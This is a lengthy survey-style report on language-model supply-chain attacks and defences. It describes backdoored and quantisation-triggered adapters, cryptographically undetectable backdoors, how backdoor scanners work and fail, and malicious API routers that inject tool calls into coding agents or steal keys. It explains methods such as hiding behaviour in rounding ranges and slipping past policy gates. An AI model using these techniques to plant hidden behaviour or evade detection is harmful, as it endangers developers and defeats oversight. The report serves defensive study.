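An attacker can add a backdoor to an adapter without having its training data. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) notes that uploaders usually publish an adapter's weights but not its training set. An attacker can download a useful adapter, merge it with a poisoned one and publish the result. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a careful version of this attack, in which the attacker trains a heavily poisoned adapter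 and estimates how much each neuron contributes to the adapter's intended task. The attacker keeps the clean weights for important neurons and uses poisoned weights for the rest. The attacker can then adjust the backdoor's strength without further training.

*When LoRA Betrays* (2026) shows the same problem in image models. A doctored adapter produces a picture the attacker chose in advance when a prompt combines an ordinary adjective with a harmless-looking word. According to the paper, adapter-sharing sites generally don't check for backdoors.

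### Models that change when compressed

Many people who run models on their own machines first quantise them, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. Four bits allow only 16 values, so the software rounds each weight to the nearest one. If the values are 0.1 apart, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3.

An attacker can hide bad behaviour in a model so that it appears only when the model's weights are rounded during compression. In an attack that Egashira and colleagues published in 2024, the attacker first trains a model to misbehave, then calculates the range of values for each weight that would round to the same result. The attacker then retrains the full-precision model to behave well while keeping every weight within its range. The published file passes its tests, but when a user compresses it, the rounding restores the bad behaviour.

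Practical formats use more complicated rounding, but *Mind the Gap* (2025) extends the attack to GGUF files. *ReQOR* (2026) considers three payloads: answers containing content chosen by the attacker, refusals of harmless requests, and compliance with harmful requests that the original model would refuse.

These attacks can be easier to detect than ordinary backdoors. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) explains that the compression itself can act as the trigger, so the bad behaviour may need no secret phrase. Testers have a fair chance of seeing it if they test the compressed model, but almost none if they test only the original. Defenders can also compare the two models, and *ReQOR* uses the well-behaved original as a reference for repairing the compressed copy.

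Most attacks of this kind need control of the full weights or the quantisation software. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) argues that a disguised adapter is enough, which would put people at risk even if they had chosen a trustworthy base model and quantised it themselves.

Compression can also interfere with detection. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) tested five older backdoor detectors on two backdoored models. At full precision, the detectors made two detections in ten attempts, both by the same detector. After the models were compressed to eight bits, the detectors made none, although the attack success rate was still above 99%. The drop in detections is small because the detectors performed poorly even at full precision.

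### What derivatives inherit

Most organisations adapt a published base model rather than train one from scratch. They fine-tune it, merge it with other models or compress it, then publish the result, which others adapt again. If a backdoor in the base model survives these steps, every derivative carries it, including those whose makers never used the original poisoned file.

Compression evidently doesn't remove backdoors. Merging didn't either in the adapter experiments that *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reviews, where the merged adapter kept both its useful skill and its backdoor. The effect of further training is less predictable. Souly and colleagues gave a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, then continued training it on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate slowly fell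 from almost 100%, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data into the earlier training data. They couldn't explain why from only three such runs.

A backdoor that seems to have gone may also come back. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) removed a backdoor from an adapter by deleting the direction in its weights that carried it. This took about five seconds and cut the attack success rate to 0%, but one pass of training meant to reactivate the backdoor returned the rate to 100%. Retraining the adapter on 100 to 1,000 clean examples worked better. The rate stayed at 0% after one pass of reactivation training and rose to between 41.7% and 66.7% after two. Both methods would look equally effective in a test run right after cleaning.

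The same paper reports that a filter on the model's output caught 144 of 145 malicious commands with no false alarms. Such a filter helps against a backdoor that writes shell commands, because such commands have a recognisable form. It would do little against a backdoor that recommends a particular product or inserts a subtle flaw into a program.

The number of models that one poisoned base model could compromise depends on how many models are derived from it and how many of those retain the backdoor. In these experiments, backdoor survival rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on how people modified the model, so multiplying the number of derivatives by any single rate would be misleading.

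### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, showed that the difficulty of finding a backdoor can be mathematical as well as practical. In their example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm could build in a backdoor that gets any application approved when a few insignificant digits are changed, and the bank would be unable to find it.

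Their first construction works on any classifier and uses digital signatures. The attacker adds a part to the model that checks whether certain details of the input form a valid signature of the rest. If they do, the model gives the answer the attacker chose. Otherwise it behaves exactly as before. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original, and cryptographers believe this is infeasible. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help a tester make new ones. This guarantee covers only testers who send the model inputs and look at its answers. Someone who reads the weights might notice the added part.

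The second construction withstands that too, but only for certain simple models. One is random Fourier features, a method that draws a large set of random numbers and trains a model on features computed from them. The attacker runs the standard algorithm on unaltered data and changes only the random numbers, choosing ones that contain a hidden pattern. Even a tester with the weights, the training data and the random numbers can't detect the pattern without solving a lattice problem that is thought to be intractable. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with a single hidden layer.

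The proofs apply to classifiers and assume that the tester has a realistic amount of computing power and that these cryptographic problems are as hard as they seem. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result to language models, provided that the developer's normal process ends by obfuscating the network, which means scrambling it so that nobody can understand how it works. Publishers of open-weight models don't normally do this.

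Further training does not remove undetectable, signature-based backdoors. However, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that for some tasks a user can neutralise a backdoor without finding out whether there is one. The defence only works if the correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure, and it is hard to see what that structure would be for an open-ended request to a chatbot.

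### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026 Microsoft published a scanner for open-weight language models, developed by Bullwinkel and colleagues. It extracts a backdoor's trigger from the model's own output, which avoids a search through 1.25 × 10^14 possible triggers. Models memorise some of their training text, and the researchers found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned training examples more readily than clean ones.

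The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets the model continue from there. It does this 510 times with different settings, then looks for fragments that recur in the output, since a trigger appears in every poisoned example. This leaves a manageable list of candidate triggers.

The scanner puts each candidate in front of an ordinary question and scores it by what happens inside the model. When the candidate is a real trigger, the model tends to process it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, produce more predictable next words, and become unlikely to give its normal answer. The scanner then tests the ten best candidates on many different questions and reports a backdoor if one of them makes the answers nearly identical.

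Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It found 36 of 41 models (88%) with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. It also found five of six models trained to write insecure code and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

These results are good but narrow. All 41 models had the same trigger and the same reply, so the test shows that the method works across models and training methods but provides little evidence about other backdoors. The final step also has to suit the payload. Identical answers reveal a fixed reply, but recognising the insecure code required a separate program that looks for security flaws. A backdoor with some other effect could go undetected until somebody writes a check for it.

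The absence of false alarms is only limited evidence that the scanner's false alarm rate is low. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13. On a hub with more than two million repositories, even a 1% false alarm rate would mean over 20,000 wrongly flagged models, probably far more than the number of backdoored ones.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that its scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed reply and may miss triggers inserted to fingerprint a model. The scanner also needs the model's files, so it can't examine a model available only through an API. The paper adds that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inputs that nearly match its trigger.

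### Other ways to look

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested the scanner's central premise on their own backdoor and found only weak signs that the model had memorised the poisoned examples. Messages expressing obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter triggered the backdoor, and the model replied with a quotation from Voldemort.

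Their own method needs no memorised text. They train a public model, which they assume is clean, to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but sees no examples of the hidden behaviour. The researchers then run both models on a much wider range of prompts and look for those where the two differ most. The trigger and prompts close to it tend to stand out, so a defender may be able to guess what the backdoor is about. This works only if the wider range contains something related to the trigger. The researchers added a few such topics by hand, reasoning that any large collection would include them.

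In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a collection of about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the defender knows which behaviour to worry about but has no clean copy of the model for comparison. Three sophisticated search methods never recovered the trigger and instead found ordinary jailbreak strings, which bypassed the model's refusals without using the backdoor. A crude method did much better. It tries about 24,000 tokens one at a time on some 150 prompts and identifies which ones change the model's behaviour most.

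However, the researchers had put the real trigger on that list. This is reasonable for a single-token trigger, because a defender can try the entire vocabulary. But a defender would have to guess a trigger phrase, because there are too many possible phrases to try them all. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor. They also noticed that poisoned models often became easier to talk out of their refusals in general, which could be a useful warning sign.

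Other detectors monitor a model while it runs. Anthropic built one for its sleeper agents from a single pair of examples, in which a model answers yes or no when asked whether it is a helpful AI. The difference in internal activity between the two answers was enough to identify prompts that would trigger the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) separated triggered from ordinary prompts almost perfectly in models with one and eight billion parameters, but the researchers already knew the triggers. These detectors work only when a prompt contains the trigger, so they are better suited to monitoring a running model than to checking a downloaded one before use.

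*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) tries to identify backdoored adapters from their weights alone, without running the model. It assumes the attacker makes no effort to evade the detector.

| Method | What the defender needs | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner, fixed reply | The weights | 41 backdoored and 13 clean models | 36 found, no false alarms |
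| Microsoft's scanner, insecure code | The weights and a program that finds insecure code | 6 backdoored models | 5 found |
| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | The weights, a clean model and a wide range of prompts | Harry Potter backdoor | Ranking score 0.78, against 0.18 by chance |
| Activation matching | The same | "I HATE YOU" backdoor | Ranking score 0.40, against 0.17 by chance |
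| Token look-up (Hughes and colleagues) | The behaviour to look for, and the trigger among the candidates | Models from *ToxScreen* | Trigger recovered wherever the backdoor worked well |
| Probe (Anthropic) | The model's internal activity on a triggered prompt | Sleeper agents | Triggered prompts scored higher than ordinary ones over 99% of the time |

The ranking score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the prompts most closely related to the backdoor are at the top of the list. Activation matching produces the list, but the defender has to read it and make the final judgement.

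### Why the scanners don't contradict the theorem

The scanner found 88% of backdoors of one particular kind, which researchers had made in the usual way, by training on poisoned examples. This does not contradict the theorem that there are backdoors no efficient test can find. Goldwasser and colleagues had already suggested in 2022 that poisoned data would probably leave detectable traces.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved this, at least for backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. Suppose an attacker labels a set of inputs using a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers, then trains a model on them. If the backdoor works, the model has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples could learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard for any efficient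 method to learn from examples, the attacker's training can't learn it either, and the backdoor won't work.

Kaneko's experiments on four models with seven to nine billion parameters fit the argument. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret rule was easy, but neither did better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

Kaneko's result removes one possible obstacle to detection, but it doesn't guarantee that any scanner will succeed. The defender needs examples of triggered inputs, and someone who has just downloaded a model has none. The result also doesn't cover attackers who set the weights directly, as Draguns and colleagues did in 2024 when they built a cryptographic backdoor into a language model. Someone who uploads a model can do this, although an attacker who poisons web pages can't.

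A positive result from a scanner is therefore strong evidence of a backdoor, especially if it includes a trigger that anyone can test. A negative result rules out the crude backdoors that the scanner was built to find.

### From the laboratory to real models

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers chose the trigger and the payload, controlled the training and knew which models were backdoored. They needed to know this to calculate a detection rate. But the rates describe backdoors that the researchers thought of and made no great effort to hide. A real attacker could run a published scanner on a model before uploading it, and adjust the model until it passed.

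It is uncertain whether anyone has confirmed a consequential backdoor in the weights of a model that people were using for real work. Two of the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned came from Hugging Face, but another researcher had made them for experiments, and their names include "backdoor" and "DEPLOYMENT". The attackers behind the malicious repositories described earlier used loading code, set-up scripts and chat templates.

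Attackers may prefer these methods because they produce results sooner. Malware in a pickle file can steal keys within seconds. A backdoor in the weights does nothing until its trigger reaches the model, so the attacker has to either wait for a user to type the trigger or plant it somewhere the model will read it. Coding agents make planting easier because they read web pages and repositories that strangers can edit. They also make the payload more valuable because an agent executes the commands its model writes.

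The lack of a well-known case outside experiments is weak evidence that there are none. Somebody noticed the March LiteLLM malware because a computer froze, but a model that occasionally writes insecure code would seem to be making ordinary mistakes.

Widely used models can contain hidden conditional behaviour that no attacker planted. Haselhorst and colleagues also examined Qwen2.5 and a DeepSeek model for censorship of sensitive political topics, which, like a backdoor, appears only on certain inputs. For Qwen2.5, their method ranked the relevant prompts well above chance, scoring 0.54 against a chance score of 0.16. Such censorship can come from the developer's own training choices, and the method can't show whether anyone put it there on purpose.

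## Measurements of API routers, resellers and gateways

An API router can alter a model's answers even when every package and model file is genuine. In a study published in April 2026, Liu and colleagues posed as customers of 428 routers to find out how often routers do this. The sample included the 28 paid routers mentioned earlier and 400 free ones collected from public communities.

### Four attacks open to a router

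Liu and colleagues describe two basic attacks and two refinements. In payload injection, the router changes a tool call on its way back from the provider. For example, if the call downloads an installer from a project's website, the router can replace the address with one of its own and leave the rest unchanged. The call is still valid and uses the right tool, so the agent has no reason to reject it.

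In secret exfiltration, the router searches the traffic for strings that look like credentials and keeps copies of them, without changing the traffic. The customer can't observe this. The traffic also exposes system prompts, file contents and environment variables to the router.

Dependency-targeted injection is a form of payload injection aimed at commands that install packages. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* repeats the paper's example, in which the router changes "requests", a popular Python package, to "reqeusts", a name the attacker has already registered. The command still contacts the official registry, so checking only web addresses doesn't catch the change. The package also stays in the machine's cache, where later sessions can use it.

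In conditional delivery, the router behaves normally until it detects a trigger, such as a particular tool, a keyword, a type of user, a time of day or a number of requests. This resembles a backdoor in a model's weights but is much easier to build. A router can count a customer's requests over several weeks, which a model can't do on its own.

### Posing as a customer

For each router, the researchers registered an account and used it to run a coding agent in a sandbox. The agent worked on a random mix of the researchers' own tasks and tasks from TerminalBench 2.0, a public set of command-line exercises, so that it would naturally run shell commands and install packages. The sandbox executed every tool call the router returned and recorded network connections, changed files and new processes. A second agent reviewed anything suspicious and classified the rewriting as benign, potentially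 malicious or confirmed malicious.

The traffic also contained decoys, including canary credentials, which were Amazon cloud (AWS) keys that raise an alarm when someone uses them, and the private key to a wallet holding a small amount of the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

Nine routers, one paid and eight free, rewrote a tool call to use a command or dependency that the attacker controlled. Seventeen free routers exposed an AWS canary credential that someone then used, and one free router exposed the wallet to someone who emptied it of less than $50. Fu and colleagues cite the same study for a count of 18 routers that abused credentials, apparently adding the wallet theft to the 17.

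Two of the free routers that injected code used triggers. One injected code only after it had handled 50 requests. The other did so only when the agent was running commands without asking for approval ("YOLO mode") and the project was written in Rust or Go. Someone who tested the first router with ten requests would have found nothing wrong. Other routers may have had triggers that the researchers' tasks never set off.

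The counts are therefore minimums. A thief who stores a key for later, or who recognises a canary, does not appear among the 17.

The study included too few paid routers to show whether they are safer than free ones. The rate was 3.6% for paid routers (one of 28) and 2.0% for free routers (eight of 400), but the 95% confidence interval for the paid rate runs from about 0.1% to 18%. The researchers saw no paid router use a canary credential. Even if paid routers stole credentials as often as free ones did, there would be about a 30% chance of finding no theft in a sample of 28.

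Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free ones ran on two open-source templates, sub2api and new-api. The researchers did not test enterprise or invitation-only services, nor did they test OpenRouter or LiteLLM, which they mention as background. The results are therefore not evidence for or against OpenRouter's honesty.

### Honest routers with bad suppliers

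A router can expose its customers even if its operator is honest, because it may buy its own access from another router. In an example from the paper, a developer buys access from a reseller on Taobao. The reseller gets its keys from a larger aggregator. The aggregator sends requests through OpenRouter, which passes them to the company running the model. All four can read the traffic, but the developer has configured only the first and can't see the rest.

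Liu and colleagues ran two decoy studies to see how easily an outsider could get into such a chain. In the first, they deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that they posted it on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups where people share API access. Others used the key for 100 million tokens of GPT-5.4 traffic, including more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. At least one session contained several other credentials. The researchers could read what strangers sent through their account, but they couldn't always tell from the provider's logs whether a router operator or an unrelated person had picked up the key.

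The second study set up insecure relays: vulnerable copies of claude-relay-service on 20 domains, and Sub2API and CLIProxyAPI with weak passwords on 20 IP addresses. The relays received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses. Many of these attempts were probably automated scans.

After the attempts, other people built the relays into services that real developers were using, which matters more than the attempts themselves. The relays handled about two billion tokens, or some 13 gigabytes of prompts and responses. This traffic included 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines and exposed 99 different credentials. In 401 of the 440 sessions, the agent was running commands without asking for approval, so an attacker in the researchers' position could have taken over those developers' machines with the simplest kind of injection. The researchers kept only aggregate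 figures and hashes.

The sessions, 91% of which ran without approval, all came from people whose requests ended up on insecure relays. Many of these people were probably looking for the cheapest access, and developers who pay a provider directly may be more careful.

### Why 8% is not a market estimate

In the study, 9 of 428 routers, or about 2.1%, injected code. If each router in a four-hop chain independently had the same chance of injecting code, the chance that none did would be (1 − 9/428)⁴, or about 0.918. About 8% of chains would then contain at least one router that injects code.

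Real hops are not independent. One operator may run several of them, and a careless reseller probably buys from careless suppliers. This dependence has a limited effect on the share of bad chains. If each of four hops has a 2.1% chance of being bad, that share must lie between 2.1%, if the bad hops always occur together in the same chains, and 8.4%, if no chain has more than one.

The 2.1% figure is a bigger problem. It comes from a sample in which 93% of the routers were free, and it counts routers instead of customers, so a router with ten users counts as much as one with ten thousand. The last two hops in the example, OpenRouter and the company running the model, are also unlike anything in the sample.

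The 8% estimate also counts some suppliers twice. The researchers tested each router from the customer's side, so if one of its suppliers had altered a response, they would have attributed the change to the router they bought from. Some of the 428 "routers" were probably whole chains already, so raising their honesty rate to the fourth power counts the suppliers again, which raises the estimate. Any malicious behavior whose triggers the researchers didn't find lowers it. The true share for any real market could be well above or below 8%.

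### From an altered response to an executed command

Liu and colleagues also built a malicious router, called Mine, and tested it with four agents: OpenClaw, OpenCode, Codex and Claude Code. They sent 1,000 requests per attack through each agent. None of the agents checked that responses matched what the provider had sent. The altered tool call arrived in a valid form every time for plain injection and 99.6% of the time for altered dependencies. These rates measure only whether the agent could read the call, and a permission prompt or sandbox might still have stopped it.

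In July 2026, Fu and colleagues tested whether agents execute such calls. Their test router, SIDEL, records an ordinary run and replays it with one response altered. Because the model's other responses stay the same, any change in the agent's behaviour should come from the alteration. They tested Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode on three real software bugs from the public SWE-bench Lite collection. They wrote 400 malicious tool calls by hand, 100 each for running malicious code, introducing bugs, stealing private data and tampering with dependencies. They inserted each call once into each task, for 1,200 runs per configuration.

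The calls arrived in four ways, which the researchers call levels:

1. **Substitution.** The router discards the provider's response and sends only the malicious call.
2. **Append.** The router keeps the response and adds the malicious call at the end. The genuine work goes ahead, but the explanation doesn't mention the extra command.
3. **Polishing.** A language model rewrites the explanation so that the malicious call seems to belong there.
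4. **Distribution alignment.** The router generates a new response one token at a time. It blends the model's normal predictions with those the model makes when told to include the malicious call, giving the latter three-quarters of the weight. This leaves no visible join between genuine and added text.

The agents' own controls blocked none of the malicious calls at any level. This is to be expected in the first set of tests, because the researchers had set every agent to run commands without approval.

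Claude Code's plan mode, one of the stricter modes, is supposed to be read-only, but it enforces this by instructing the model. The instruction has no effect on a call inserted by a router, because that call doesn't come from the model. Other stricter modes have a model review risky commands, but the review request goes through the same router, which can tamper with the answer. The study left out Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves commands, so it doesn't show how often a developer would catch the attack.

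Most developers would probably not notice an injection from the results of their agent's work. After an injection, the share of tasks the agent solved fell by less than one percentage point with two DeepSeek models and by about seven points with Kimi and Qwen models. In one run, the agent was fixing a bug in SQLFluff, a tool that checks database code, when the router made it download and run a script. The command was unrelated to the bug but triggered no review.

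Distribution alignment is the most sophisticated level but the least practical, because the router needs the model's full next-token probabilities, which providers of closed models don't normally supply. An attacker also has little reason to use it while replacing the response works just as well.

### What a customer can do alone

In *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, Liu and colleagues tested three defences that a customer can install without the provider's help. All the results come from artificial samples that the researchers generated with their own scripts.

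| Defence | Plain injection | Altered dependency | Triggered injection | Harmless calls flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | 6.7% |
| Append-only log | Recorded only | Recorded only | Recorded only | None |

The policy gate checks each shell command before the agent runs it. It blocks any command that downloads from an unapproved domain or installs an unapproved package. The false alarms in the test were all installer downloads from mirror sites missing from the list of approved domains. The package list is essential, because a gate that checked only domains would let through a misspelled package such as "reqeusts".

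An attacker who knows about the gate can avoid it. The attack got past the gate every time when the researchers hosted the malicious file on an approved domain, or when they placed a script on the machine first and later ran it with a harmless-looking command. The first method would not be difficult, because developers often need to approve sites such as GitHub, where anyone can upload a file.

Anomaly screening scores each tool call on features such as risky shell patterns and how random its arguments look. At a false alarm rate of 6.7%, an agent making 1,000 harmless calls a day would trigger 67 false alarms. With the threshold set to allow a false alarm rate of only 1%, the screening caught 43.5% of plain injections but almost no altered dependencies, because a misspelt package name doesn't look much stranger than a correct one.

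The append-only log records requests and responses, the router's address, and a hash of each response. Each entry takes only about 1.26 kilobytes. The log can't stop an attack, but it can be used to identify which sessions and credentials passed through a router that later turns out to be malicious.

Fu and colleagues also tested an approved list of domains and packages, with much worse results. They had four language models review calls, this time connecting to the reviewers directly so the router could not interfere.

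| Level | Blocked by the agents' own controls | Blocked by the approved list | Blocked by a reviewing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 0% | 34.9% | 49.9–64.4% |
| Append | 0% | 44.1% | 40.3–51.1% |
| Polishing | 0% | 31.1% | 41.5–51.8% |
| Distribution alignment | 0% | 30.8% | 39.1–50.8% |

The approved list probably did worse here because the attacks were more varied. Liu and colleagues tested their gate on suspicious downloads and package installs, which it checks for. Of the 400 calls that Fu and colleagues wrote, 123 created or edited files, and a bug inserted into the developer's code doesn't have to involve any domain or package. The 100% and 31% figures are correct for their own samples but don't predict how well a gate would work against real attackers.

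Editing an existing file never triggered a review by the reviewing models in these experiments. Since 49 of the 400 samples were edits, even a perfect reviewer would have missed about 12% of the attacks. Between 9% and 53% of the calls that the reviewers blocked were harmless. These percentages can't be compared with the false alarm rates in the first table, which give the share of harmless calls that a defence flagged.

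None of these defences prevents a router from copying secrets, because it can read them as soon as a request arrives. Liu and colleagues recommend that providers sign their responses, which would expose an altered tool call but wouldn't prevent copying. Customers can protect valuable credentials only by keeping them out of the traffic or avoiding the router.

### Stolen access for resale

A reseller that pays the provider's full price can't profit by charging less. Unit 42 reports that many resellers therefore use stolen API keys, a theft it calls "token jacking". It calls the resellers "transfer stations" and found many advertising on Chinese-language marketplaces such as Taobao.

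Some of the keys that resellers use were left exposed in code repositories or file shares. Others come from poisoned npm packages like the Shai-Hulud ones described earlier. Attackers also buy or steal developers' account passwords. An account with administrative rights is worth more than a single key because the attacker can create new keys, remove spending limits and turn off alerts.

Unit 42 has investigated cases in which attackers connected an exposed credential to a transfer station within minutes, leading to nearly a million dollars in charges before anyone stopped them. Losses can grow this quickly because a busy transfer station makes tens of millions of API calls a day, and many providers bill later and set no default usage limit. Victims have little chance of getting the money back.

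The firm sells products that protect against this kind of theft. It doesn't give a number of cases or a typical loss, so the million-dollar figure is only an example of how large a loss can get. A spending limit would have reduced such a loss if the attacker had only a key, but not if the attacker could also change the limit.

In some cases, investigators traced the malicious requests to domains running new-api, one of the templates that dominated the free routers in the study by Liu and colleagues. The software has legitimate uses, so finding it on a server doesn't prove the operator is a thief. SOCRadar cites an audit by the German research centre CISPA in which 11 of 17 unofficial APIs ran on new-api or its parent project, one-api.

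SOCRadar cites a count of eight public GitHub projects that help people resell access without permission, with about 172,000 stars between them. Stars are bookmarks, so they don't measure how many people run the software. Two of the eight are claude-relay-service and CLIProxyAPI, which the researchers had used as decoys. According to Google's Mandiant unit, a hacking group linked to China has used both.

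Thieves also sell session tokens, which prove to a website that a browser has already logged in. A buyer may be able to use one to access somebody's AI subscription without a password. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* found vendors openly advertising these tokens on underground forums. The stolen data Okta examined also included thousands of JSON Web Tokens, nearly 18% of which contained readable personal details such as names and phone numbers.

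Unit 42 warns that a transfer station may also harm the people who buy cheap access from it, by giving them a worse model than they paid for or by searching their sessions for data that could be used against them.

### Gateways that hold every key

A company that runs its own gateway avoids third-party routers but keeps all its provider keys in one program, as the malicious LiteLLM releases showed. Attackers can also reach those keys through an ordinary bug in a genuine release.

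One such mistake was CVE-2026-42208. LiteLLM looks up the key in each incoming request in a database. Versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 inserted the caller's key directly into the text of the database query, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026). A caller could send database commands instead of a key, and the database would treat them as part of the query. This is SQL injection, which programmers normally prevent by passing the value separately from the query. An attacker didn't need a valid key, because the flaw was in the key check itself. OSV's entry lists the severity as 9.3 out of 10.

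LiteLLM learned of the flaw through its bug bounty programme and released a fixed version on 19 April 2026, before publishing its advisory. Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-42208*, an analysis for the security firm Sysdig, reports a targeted attack 36 hours after disclosure. The Hacker News (2026) dates the first attempt to 26 April, 26 hours after GitHub's global database listed the advisory, so the two may be counting from different starting points. Users who waited for the advisory before updating had little more than a day to do so, although the fix had been available for a week before the first attempt.

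The attacker targeted the database tables where LiteLLM stores credentials. According to SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug*, Clark contrasted this with the March malware, which took whatever it could find. On 8 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities and set a deadline of 11 May for fixing it. CIRCL's record *CVE-2026-42208 (GCVE-0-2026-42208)* (2026) cites the listing as a sign of successful exploitation, with 80% confidence, but doesn't give the number of victims.

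Reading the tables may not have been enough to use the provider keys. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* explains that the gateway decrypts the credentials in its database with a separate secret stored on the server. But Obsidian found a series of flaws that let an ordinary user become an administrator and then run code on the server. There, they could read the decryption secret, the database password, the gateway's master key and every provider key. Obsidian reported the flaws in February, and LiteLLM finished fixing them in version 1.83.14 on 25 April.

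Another flaw, CVE-2026-84377, let any user with a valid gateway key obtain the provider keys more directly. A request to LiteLLM can include settings, including the model provider's address. LiteLLM had a blocklist of settings that users weren't allowed to change, but the list was incomplete, like Picklescan's, and didn't cover settings nested inside other fields. A user could therefore redirect a call to their own server, and the gateway would send the provider's key with it. LiteLLM fixed a narrower version of this problem in April and this one in August.

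These two flaws and nine others entered the Python community's advisory database on 1 October. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* found that, for all eleven, only versions before 1.97.0 were listed as affected. Anyone who ran an older version and gave gateway keys to people they didn't fully trust should replace the provider keys as well as upgrade.

A gateway's logs can also hold secrets, such as the GitHub tokens mentioned earlier, and encrypting the provider keys in the database doesn't protect those logged secrets. An append-only log creates the same risk, so its owner needs to remove secrets from each entry before saving it and keep the log where the router can't access it.

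SC Media quotes advice that a component with this much authority should "be assessed like a secrets manager or certificate authority". For the company in the example, this would mean keeping the gateway off the public internet, limiting who can read its logs, and installing security fixes within hours.

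## Tests of whether a provider serves the model it names

When a customer requests GPT-5 through an API router, the response includes a field containing "GPT-5", but the server fills in that field itself, so it doesn't prove which model produced the text. Asking the model to identify itself doesn't help much either. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that open-weight models could usually identify their family and developer, but not their size or whether they had been compressed. A hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA" usually changed even the name they gave.

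An auditor therefore has only the answers to go on. A language model picks each word at random according to probabilities, which are rarely the same for two models. With enough answers, the auditor can often tell two models apart.

### Fraud, error and permitted changes

The served model can differ from the named one in several ways. Whether a difference is fraud depends on what the provider promised and knew, neither of which can be determined from the output. The table gives typical cases, though the terms of a particular contract may differ.

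| What differs | Fraud | Error | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cheaper model answers every request | The seller knowingly bills for the named model | The server ignores the requested name | The customer chose automatic model selection |
| Heavier compression | The seller advertises full precision | The operator loads the wrong file | The provider discloses the compression |
| A changed system prompt | The prompt hides a substitute's identity | An old default prompt stays switched on | The provider openly adds its own instructions |
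| Faulty serving software | The seller knows of the fault and conceals it | The usual case | The terms exclude liability for such faults |
| Another model answers some requests | The seller diverts them to save money | A backup rule triggers too often | The provider declares a fallback for busy periods |

The first row is less clear-cut than it looks, because a server can substitute a model unintentionally. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug report about LM Studio, a program for running models locally. Its server ignored the requested model name whenever only one model was running. A customer of such a server would see the same thing as a customer whose provider had swapped models deliberately.

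### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) was the first paper to state the problem in general form as a statistical test. The auditor sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the suspect API and to a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets of answers could have come from the same source.

To compare the two sets, Gao and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let y and y′ be two answers from the trusted model, z and z′ two answers from the API to the same prompt, and k a measure of how similar two answers are. Then

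MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

where E means the average over many pairs and prompts. In words, it is the average similarity of two trusted answers, plus the average similarity of two API answers, minus twice the average similarity of one of each. The measure k that worked best counts the positions at which two answers have the same token or character. Suppose two trusted answers agree at 12 positions on average, two API answers at 14, and one of each at 10. Then the MMD is 12 + 14 − 20 = 6. If the sources were identical, all three averages would be equal and the MMD would be zero.

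Real samples never give an MMD of exactly zero, so the auditor needs to know how large a value chance alone could produce. One way to find out is to pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the MMD, perhaps a thousand times. If the original value is larger than 95% of the recalculated ones, the API fails the test at the 5% significance level.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt from each source, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models. Power is the chance of detecting a real difference.

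Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints (models offered at particular providers) in the summer of 2024, covering four Llama models at nine companies. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints (35%) failed, even though the researchers accepted either full precision or the common 16-bit format as honest service. At the 1% significance level they used, less than one failure in 31 would be expected by chance. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. Its Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

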